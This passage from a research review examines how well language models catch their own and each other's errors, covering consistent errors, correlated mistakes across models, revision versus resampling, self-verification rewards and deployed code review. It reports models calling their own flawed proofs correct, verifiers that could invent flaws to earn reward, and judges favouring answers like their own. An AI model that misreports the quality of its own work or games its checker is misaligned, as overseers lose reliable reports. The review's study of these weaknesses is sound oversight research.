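| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Self-critique was worse on consistent errors in every case, but still better than guessing. The larger Qwen model did slightly worse on them than the smaller one, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

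A detector that measures how much a model's answers vary did much worse, with an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on consistent errors. This is almost true by definition, because the team selected errors that don't vary, and correct answers sometimes vary.

Their remedy uses a second model's internal states. They train a probe, a small neural network that predicts from a model's activations whether an answer is wrong. One probe uses the activations of the model that wrote the answer. Another uses those of a second model, the verifier, as it processes the same question and answer. The final score is

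error score = (1 − λ) × score from own activations + λ × score from verifier's activations

where the team chooses λ, between 0 and 1, by testing different values on separate data. Adding the verifier raised the AUROC on consistent errors for all four models on both sets of questions, by between 1.5 and 8 points when the probes were trained on the same kind of question.

The improvement probably comes more from the verifier's ability than from its being a different model, since the verifier in these tests was always larger than the model that wrote the answer. In a separate comparison on Qwen2.5-7B's consistent errors in science, using a model from a different family helped a little, but using a larger model helped more. Qwen2.5-7B's own activations scored 0.825. Adding activations from a 3-billion-parameter model raised the score to 0.836 with Qwen and 0.845 with Llama. With Qwen2.5-72B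 as the verifier, the score was 0.869, and the best λ was 1, meaning that the smaller model's own activations added nothing. With Llama-3.1-70B, the score was 0.879.

The probe on Qwen2.5-7B's own activations also scored far higher than the model's verdicts, which scored 0.62 on the same errors. Part of this gap comes from training on labelled examples, which can teach a probe what kinds of questions the model gets wrong. But a probe trained only on trivia questions still scored 0.75 on science questions, so the model's activations seem to carry some information about its consistent errors that its verdicts don't reflect.

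### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

Checking can catch even a consistent error if it uses a different method from solving. Lu and colleagues found that, across their nine benchmarks, checking helped most on GSM8K, AIME, 3-SAT and Sudoku, and less on the tests of common sense and specialised knowledge. This was true whether the critic was the model itself, another model from the same family or a model from a different family.

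A critic can check a Sudoku or 3-SAT solution without searching for one, but it can't reliably judge a claim about facts it doesn't know. There is no obvious shortcut for checking matrix multiplication either, because the natural way is to multiply again. The difference between mathematics and factual knowledge fits the earlier PaLM-2 results, in which larger models judged their own answers better on GSM8K but not on TruthfulQA.

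Models gained little from checking themselves, even on the four favourable benchmarks. Models gained more from other critics on easier benchmarks, but their gains from self-critique showed no such pattern. The selection problem is a likely reason, since another critic can often solve the questions the generator got wrong when the benchmark is easy.

Lu and colleagues use the critic's accuracy relative to the generator's as one measure to separate the two groups of tasks. This measure is unreliable because a critic can score well on a hard test such as AIME by rejecting nearly everything. The difference in verifier gain is better evidence, but it is averaged over models of many sizes, so it doesn't show whether the difference between tasks widens as models grow.

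### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Checking a fact can be easier than producing it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight models on ten paraphrases of each of 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models came from four families, with one model of 3 to 4 billion parameters and one of 11 to 14 billion from each. During training, the researchers asked the models to supply the missing part of a fact and to judge right and wrong proposals for it.

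The models learned to judge the proposals before they could recall the facts, so for a while a model could judge well but almost never produce the answer itself. With more training this gap usually closed, and it closed sooner in larger models. When the team then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed while judgement declined more slowly, and larger models kept more of their ability to judge.

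This seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' finding that models gain almost nothing from checking their own trivia answers. But Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong proposals, whereas in self-critique the model judges wrong answers that it found plausible itself. Filtering its own answers also can't help a model that recognises the right answer but never produces it, though that model could still approve the right answer when another model gives it.

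After the team trained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one. Such a model would rarely write the outdated answer itself, but would approve it if another model did. A test of self-critique would miss this weakness in cross-critique.

The team found similar stages in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 when they asked the models about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could recall and judge recent, widely reported facts. With older or less widely reported facts, they could often judge but not recall them, or do neither. Larger models learn facts from less exposure, so increasing model size probably shifts the stage where models can judge but not recall to rarer facts instead of removing it.

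### Do better models make the same mistakes?

Asking another model about a consistent error helps only if that model doesn't share it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are after allowing for their accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models choose the same option, averaged over questions. Expected agreement assumes that the models are right on unrelated sets of questions and spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. If each model is right on 80% of four-option questions, both should be right on 64% and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is 0.28.

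The team applied this to 130 models on two demanding benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models were more similar to each other, and the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure: when two models are both wrong, how often do they give the same wrong answer? They used two public leaderboards and estimated the effects of accuracy and of a shared developer separately:

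| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Increase if both come from one company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation above average accuracy | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

A shared base architecture added another 7.6 points on Hugging Face. Models from the same developer therefore make more similar errors, but on Helm, high accuracy had a much larger effect than a shared developer.

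Neither measure isolates shared false beliefs. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, point out that the similarity score also counts agreement on right answers. Two models that solve the same half of a four-option test and never choose the same wrong option would have a similarity of 0.25. Kim and colleagues' measure avoids this problem, but its random baseline treats all wrong options as equally likely. Strong models may rule out the absurd options and choose the most plausible wrong one, while weak models guess among them all. Strong models would then agree more when wrong without having learned the same falsehood.

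Some wrong options attract many models, so Tieman and Markou used the other models in their set to estimate how often wrong answers would coincide on each question, and counted only agreement beyond that. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, this excess was modest, averaging about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Their analysis adjusts for accuracy, so it doesn't test whether the excess is larger among better models.

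### Shared errors in current models

The best evidence on recent models concerns their judgement of other models' work. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses on RewardBench, a test with known preferences. They measured how strongly the judges' errors correlate, with 0 meaning unrelated and 1 meaning identical:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation |
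|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 |

Among the six frontier models, the errors of models from different developers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as those of Gemini models with each other. Choosing a model from another developer therefore did little to make the errors more independent. The correlation between a frontier model's errors and a small model's errors was only 0.07.

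A low correlation doesn't make a small model a good critic, however. With only two responses to choose from, two judges that are both wrong have made the same mistake. If both have error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, the second repeats a share e + ρ(1 − e) of the first one's errors. A similar calculation works when their accuracies differ. Applied to the averages in this experiment, it gives:

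| Second judge | Frontier judge's errors it disputes | Frontier judge's right choices it disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary frontier judge with unrelated errors | 89% | 11% |
| Real frontier judge from another developer | 52% | 6% |
| Small open-weight judge | 57% | 33% |

The small judge disputes slightly more of the errors, but it also disputes a third of the correct choices. The real frontier judge misses nearly half of the errors because it makes the same ones.

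Wrong labels may explain some of the high correlation. A judge with 92% accuracy makes about 32 errors on the 400 pairs in this comparison. If ten pairs had the wrong label and every judge chose the better response in each, those ten alone would produce a correlation of about 0.3. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing labels hardly affected the correlation among the small models, but those models make so many real errors that a few wrong labels matter less.

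The cause is also unclear. The team adjusted for how hard each pair was for the small models, and the correlation among frontier models barely changed, but this adjustment mostly misses pairs that are hard only for frontier models. Training three small models further with reinforcement learning slightly reduced their error correlation, so this kind of training alone doesn't seem to be the cause.

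### When a smaller deficit is bad news

The self-critique deficit could narrow because models share more errors, without any model getting better at checking itself. Suppose a critic catches 30% of its own errors and 60% of other models' errors, a deficit of 30 points. If the other models come to share most of its false beliefs, it might still catch 30% of its own errors but only 40% of theirs. The deficit would then fall to 10 points because cross-critique got worse, and a study that reported only the deficit would make this look like progress.

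For this to happen, critics must also approve answers that match their own errors. Goel and colleagues found some evidence of this when nine judge models graded other models' written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

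The adjusted correlation between similarity and marks was weaker in most of the larger judges. It fell from 0.60 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-72B, and from 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.45 for the 70B version, but was 0.65 at both sizes of Gemma-2. Larger models may therefore be less inclined to approve an answer merely because it resembles their own, even if they share more errors with each other.

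### How far do models still differ?

Tan and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against a shared set of blind spots. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. This understates their overlap, because it counts only questions where Llama gave the same wrong answer every time. Llama is also much larger and should know many facts that Qwen doesn't, so two equally strong models might overlap more.

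Multiple-choice tests probably overstate the overlap between models' errors. Two models with different misconceptions may still pick the same option because there are only a few to choose from. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on GPQA, looking at cases where both models were wrong. GPT-4.1 chose the same option as Claude Haiku 4.5 in 10 of 15 cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 10 of 14 and Opus 4.7 in 6 of 12. Chance would give between 27% and 38%, allowing for each model's tendency to pick certain letters. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, even a single model often had no consistent most common wrong answer.

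Measures of agreement in other settings also need careful interpretation. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), frontier models agreed with each other more than small models did, and 2026 models more than 2024 models. But newer models also agreed more with human readers, so shared errors may not explain the trend. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when they forecast real events. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so two models' errors can correlate just because they are measured against the same outcomes. For example, two forecasters who said 50% every time would have an error correlation of 1.

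In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough, open-ended numerical estimates of unknown quantities. The errors of two estimates had a correlation of 0.91 when both came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. A different model therefore gave a more independent second opinion than the same model did, though much of the error was common to both. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others.

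## When is it useful to have a model check its own work?

People have models check their own work to revise an answer, to decide whether to trust it, or to reward a model during training. Self-critique improves revision most when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. On other tasks, revision makes some right answers wrong as well as fixing wrong ones, and small models usually do better if they use the same computation for more attempts. In some model families, self-critique becomes a better guide to which answers to trust as size increases, but in others it fails. In training, the reward needs to depend partly on an answer key or on people's judgements, because a model trained only on its own judgements learns to repeat the mistakes it can't detect.

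### Revising an answer

Some early studies of self-correction reported large gains because they used the answer key to decide when a model should stop revising. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4's accuracy fell when it revised its answers unaided and rose when the program stopped it at a correct answer. Stopping there prevents the model from replacing a right answer with a wrong one. On a four-option question, even a program with no ability to find mistakes would reach the right answer within three revisions if it picked an untried option at random each time the key marked its answer wrong.

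Other studies started from weak first answers. If the first prompt leaves out an instruction that the revision prompt includes, the second answer may improve even if the model finds no mistake. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues reviewed this work in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models improve their own best answers on general tasks. The main obstacle was finding the errors. Self-correction worked when models had reliable outside feedback, such as the output of a program, or had been fine-tuned on a large amount of data. It also worked on a few unusually suitable tasks, such as those whose answers can be split into parts.

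Many open-weight models still lose accuracy when they revise. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 of them on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K and Corr2Cause (questions about cause and effect). Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. With p again standing for accuracy without checking,

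change in accuracy = (1 − p) × recovery rate − p × harm rate

where the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. Revision therefore helps only if the recovery rate is more than p / (1 − p) times the harm rate. A model with 50% accuracy needs a ratio above 1, while a model with 90% accuracy needs a ratio above 9.

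Llama-3.1-70B fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers on BoolQ and made only 5.4% of its right ones wrong, a ratio of about 6.5. But 89% of its first answers were right, so the ratio had to be above 8 for revision to raise accuracy, and accuracy fell by 1.1 points. As models improve, revision becomes riskier unless they also get much better at keeping right answers.

Stronger models may also fix a smaller share of their errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the weaker models corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the stronger model's rate. The paper attributes this to "deeper" errors in the stronger model. The models came from different developers, so size may not be the reason.

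In one of Zhang's largest gains, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K after revising its answers. But Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured 76.7% for Llama-3.1-8B on the same test in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*. The model's first answers in Zhang's experiment were far below what it can do, perhaps because it ran out of space or used a format that the scoring program missed, and revision recovered only part of that loss.

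The wording of the request also matters. On BoolQ, Zhang tried five revision prompts with 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it the least, and more forceful requests to change the answer spoiled more answers than they fixed.

Results are much better when the model can check its answer against explicit conditions. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models revise answers to several kinds of problem. The table shows accuracy before and after revision on logical formulas (SAT), open-ended reasoning tasks from BBEH, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions by experts:

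| Model | SAT | BBEH | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 17.0% → 25.7% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 38.2% → 43.4% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 28.8% → 31.9% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 35.3% → 47.0% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini Pro (3 Pro on SAT and BBEH, 2.5 Pro on HLE) | 97.0% → 100% | 80.9% → 82.3% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

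On SAT, revision turned a right answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of questions. On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned about three quarters of its right answers, but its accuracy still rose slightly because it also corrected some of its many wrong ones. That looks more like guessing again than finding errors. The experiment didn't compare revision with a second independent attempt, so some of the other gains may come from having another try too.

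Gemini Pro gained the least, partly because it had fewer errors to fix. Stav and colleagues suggest that it may also correct itself while solving the problem, as Lu and colleagues suggested for Qwen3 and DeepSeek.

Self-critique is also hardly necessary for SAT, since a short program can check a solution perfectly. The result matters more for tasks that have clear conditions but no such program. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how checkable each BBEH task was, and revision helped more on tasks with higher ratings (rank correlation of 0.65).

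### Revision compared with more attempts

Revision takes several times as much computation as a single answer, and extra computation usually raises accuracy however a model uses it. A fair comparison therefore gives revision and the alternative the same amount of computation. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) did this with three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 150 questions from each of two mathematics tests.

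In one method, Self-Refine, the model answers a question, then criticises and rewrites its answer three times. Mirzaei compared it with a majority vote over as many separate answers as the same number of generated tokens would buy. In another comparison, the model wrote eight answers, and either the model picked the best or a program counted votes among the same eight:

| Model and test | One answer | Self-Refine | Vote at the same cost | Model picks from eight | Vote among the same eight |
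|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

In five of the six cases, Self-Refine had the same accuracy as a single answer but generated about five or six times as much text. It did worse than voting at every model size, and the difference was still statistically significant at 7 billion parameters.

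Having a model pick the best of eight answers became less harmful as model size increased. The two smaller models did clearly worse than a simple count of the answers, while the 7B model did only one or two points worse, which could be chance. The improvement was not steady, since the 3B model lost the most on MATH-500. Part of the smallest model's problem was that it picked the first answer about three quarters of the time. When another method let it decide whether to try again, it judged all its answers correct and never retried.

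Meng and Zhang (2026), in *ODSA*, tested newer and mostly larger models on 50 HLE questions and 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with three runs of each method. The last four methods in the table cost about the same per question:

| Method | Gemma 4 31B, HLE | GPT-OSS-120B, HLE | DeepSeek V4 Flash, HLE | Gemma 4 31B, code | GPT-OSS-120B, code | DeepSeek V4 Flash, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
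| One answer | 42.7% | 45.3% | 62.0% | 81.3% | 86.7% | 98.7% |
| One revision | 44.7% | 39.3% | 60.7% | 76.0% | 79.3% | 95.3% |
| Repeated revision | 54.0% | 44.0% | 64.0% | 90.0% | 73.3% | 95.3% |
| Majority vote | 44.7% | 49.3% | 65.3% | – | – | – |
| Model picks the best | 37.3% | 53.3% | 74.7% | 78.7% | 88.0% | 99.3% |
| Model combines the answers | 60.7% | 52.7% | 69.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 98.7% |

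A single revision lowered accuracy in five of the six columns. Repeated revision helped Gemma considerably but lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy on code by 13 points. For GPT-OSS and DeepSeek, picking the best answer worked better than taking a vote, but for Gemma it did not. This fits Mirzaei's finding that choosing becomes less harmful as models get larger, but three models from different developers aren't enough to establish a trend. With so few questions, differences of a few points may also be due to chance.

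The most consistent of these methods had the model read all its attempts and write a new answer. Where the attempts disagree, at least one is wrong, which gives the model a clue about where to look. Comparing answers in pairs also worked better than scoring each one separately on the same budget in *V1* (2026). *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) examined how to divide a budget between writing answers and checking them, and concluded that as the budget grows, the number of answers should grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks on each.

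Revision can still be part of such a mix. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) proposes that a model revise each of several attempts before the vote, which may let the vote cancel some harmful revisions. In ODSA, Meng and Zhang's own method, one copy of the model decides when to request new attempts, compare them or submit one for a final check. The checker must assume that the submitted answer is wrong and look for the reason. If it finds one, it writes a rival answer for further comparison. ODSA did best or tied for best in five of the six columns, but its lead over the simpler method of combining answers was usually small.

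### Deciding whether to trust an answer

A check can be useful even if the answer never changes. If it gives right answers higher scores than wrong ones, a program can use the answers with the highest scores and send the rest to a person. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* tested this on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a school science test. After choosing an answer, each model judged whether that answer was true, and the probability the model gave to the word "True" served as the score.

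The study also tried two cheaper scores that need no second check. Both use the probability that the model gives to the text of the answer, either averaged over its tokens or taken as a whole. The table shows the error rate among the half of answers with the highest scores:

| Model and test | All answers | Average probability | Self-critique | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, ARC-Challenge | 50.8% | 46.2% | 32.1% | 29.9% |
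| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC-Challenge | 39.8% | 36.2% | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, TruthfulQA | 56.1% | 49.1% | 52.3% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 47.1% | 39.2% | 35.1% | 25.7% |

(The last column uses the answers with the highest total probability, which are sometimes different answers.)

On the science questions, self-critique was much more useful in the 7B Qwen model than in the 1.5B model. This is partly because the 7B model was right more often to begin with, but it also separated right from wrong answers better, with an AUROC of 0.89 compared with 0.77. An application that could tolerate a 10% error rate could use the 7B model's answers to 46% of the questions, but the 1.5B model's answers to only 10%.

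The improvement didn't carry over to other model families or to common misconceptions. DeepSeek's 8B reasoning model scored slightly below 0.5 on ARC-Challenge, so its verdicts were no better than guesses. TinyLlama scored 0.36 on TruthfulQA, so it tended to rate its wrong answers above its right ones. Even for Qwen2.5 7B, total probability separated right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA better than self-checking did, and it doesn't require an extra check.

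The set-up probably makes self-critique look better than it would be on answers the models wrote themselves. For each question, a program picked the option whose text had the highest average probability, but the model might have picked another if asked directly. Some of the errors therefore came from the scoring rule, and a model can easily reject an answer it wouldn't have given. The method also didn't let the DeepSeek model reason. It got only 28% of the science questions right, hardly better than chance, so its failure is weak evidence about reasoning models in normal use.

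A score for the first answer could also help decide when to revise. Zhang trained classifiers to predict whether a revision would help, using features such as confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while selective revision left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that the test questions were separate from those used to develop the classifiers.

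### Rewarding a model for passing its own checks

Errors that a critic accepts do more damage in training, because the model learns to repeat them. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 50% of the time, makes various slips 40% of the time, and gives an answer based on a false belief the other 10%. As a critic, it accepts 95% of the correct answers, 10% of the slips and 95% of the answers based on the false belief. A developer trains it to reproduce the mix of answers it accepted, then repeats the process:

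| | Correct | Slips | False belief | Answers it accepts | Own errors it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 61% | 73% |
| After one round | 77.9% | 6.6% | 15.6% | 89% | 30% |
| After two rounds | 82.7% | 0.7% | 16.5% | 94% | 9% |

Accuracy rises because the slips disappear. But the false belief becomes more common, and the model catches few of its remaining errors. A developer who relied on the model's verdicts would see a 94% success rate when only 83% of the answers are right. The outcome can be worse if the critic accepts a wrong answer more readily than the correct one, because training would then favour the wrong answer. Such a shift may explain why self-filtering soon stopped helping in Song and colleagues' training experiments.

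Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that when a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. DeepSeek addressed this by rewarding the model for honest self-assessment.

Mathematicians graded proofs as 0 (fatally flawed), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 1 (complete), and the team trained the verifier to predict these grades. The verifier could have received full reward for giving a bad proof the right grade while inventing the flaws, so the team trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real. Adding this check to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of its critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, as scored by the second model, without lowering its grading accuracy.

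The generator then learned to write a proof followed by a critique and grade of its own. Its reward was

reward = 0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × self-assessment score

where the verifier supplies the proof grade. The self-assessment score is 1 minus the difference between the two grades, multiplied by the quality of the critique. A worthless proof that the model calls perfect earns 0. If the model admits that the proof is worthless and explains why, it can earn up to 0.24, and a correct proof with an accurate assessment can earn 1. The model therefore gains from admitting failure, but gains more from fixing the proof first.

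As the generator improved, its errors became harder for the verifier to find, so the team retrained the verifier on new proofs. In the last two rounds, models supplied all the grades. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and a proof received a low grade only if enough analyses reported flaws that further checks confirmed. Repeating the analysis helps find flaws that the verifier detects only some of the time, but not flaws it never detects. If it detects a flaw one time in twenty, 64 analyses have a 96% chance of finding it at least once.

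In one test, the generator revised its proofs up to seven times, and their grades rose. The team's own verifier assigned those grades, so the test can't detect errors that both models miss. The competition results are stronger evidence because human experts assessed the proofs and confirmed complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Finding these solutions took a great deal of computation, since the search for each problem started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each one.

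Bao and colleagues addressed a different problem. Critiques in training data are often about answers from an older version of the model. They trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model in three rounds and had each version critique the answers of all three. The third version's critique accuracy was 32.5% on the second version's answers but 24.8% on its own. The researchers attribute the gap to a mismatch between the training data and the model's current answers.

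However, the third version's answers were harder for every critic. The first two versions scored only 19.6% and 19.3% on them, so the third version was the best critic of its own work. The same was true of their DeepSeek model. The drop therefore seems to come more from harder answers than from any special difficulty in critiquing its own.

One training method improved results by having the model critique its current answers and then write several corrections after each critique. The critique's reward is the share of those corrections that match the answer key, minus a penalty for invented claims. Compared with the best alternative, the method raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests by 5.4 points for the DeepSeek model and 3.7 points for Qwen. Some of the gain may come from better problem-solving, since a critique that simply works out the right answer would also earn the reward.

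### Evidence from deployment

The largest deployment with published results is OpenAI's code reviewer, which uses the same underlying model as its coding agent, Codex. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that by October 2025 the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. It commented on 36% of the changes that Codex had written entirely. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written code.

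The team concludes that the reviewer is similarly effective on human-written code and Codex's code. But these percentages measure how often its comments were useful, not how many errors it missed. When the team tested the reviewer on known bugs, it found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's, and reducing its reasoning budget hurt its performance more on Codex's code. The model may be worse at finding its own bugs, or Codex's bugs may be harder for any reviewer to find.

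An earlier reviewing model flagged the bugs in that test, and people confirmed them. The test is therefore unlikely to include errors that both generations of reviewer tend to miss, which are the errors that would make up a shared blind spot.

OpenAI keeps its code reviewer separate from the checks it uses to reward Codex during training. The training checks should catch as many errors as possible, even at the risk of false alarms, but developers soon ignore a reviewer that is often wrong. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models frequently reject correct code. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when Trębacz and colleagues gave it access to the whole codebase and let it run programs.

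Current models have also been tested for favouritism. Anthropic tested whether its models rate transcripts more highly when the prompt attributes them to Claude. *Section 4b*, a summary of the results in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an effect below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and a larger effect for the lighter Haiku 4.5. *The Quiet Bundling* reports that coding agents running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 did not rate their own company's code more favourably. Neither test measures how many of its own errors a model misses.

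### Choosing a check

The best choice depends on whether an outside check exists and on how well the model can compare answers:

| Task | Models up to about 7 billion parameters | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| A program can fully check the answer | Run the program | Run the program |
| Reasoning problems with short answers | Vote over several attempts | Combine or compare several attempts |
| Factual questions | Look up the fact or ask a stronger model | Look up the fact |
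| Code or documents without complete tests | Have a stronger model review them | Review them in a fresh session and with a strong model from another developer |

The recommendations for larger models are less certain, because the comparisons at equal cost cover only a few of them.

A program that checks only part of what matters needs more care. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) compared ways of improving code at equal budgets of four, eight or sixteen model calls. One method generated several candidate programs and selected one mainly by its score from an analyser that looks for problems without running the code. This method matched or beat both self-refinement and a separate reviewer agent in most comparisons on measures that the selection didn't directly optimise.

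Having the model revise its code until the analyser reported no issues was less successful. The analyser reported fewer issues, but a model acting as judge rated the code lower, and the share of programs that worked correctly fell by up to 9.9 percentage points on one test. This share did not fall on newer contest problems, so the drop may be partly specific to the older test.

A second model makes mistakes of its own. In Song's experiment with planted errors, a fresh session of the model that wrote the material scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on code (an F1 score of 40.7 against 37.2) but much lower on technical tutorials (24.5 against 42.1). Song didn't test these differences for significance. About 9% of the outside models' false alarms seemed to come from gaps in their knowledge. Most of these claimed that a tool or feature in the text did not exist, perhaps because the reviewer's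 training data didn't cover it.

Human review is hard to compare at equal cost, because people's time isn't measured in tokens. Trębacz and colleagues offer a rule for deciding which problems are worth showing to a person:

value of a comment = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment takes ten minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another twenty. If catching the bug would save five hours, the comment is worth showing even if it has only a 10% chance of being right. A comment that would save only five minutes isn't worth showing even if it is certainly right.
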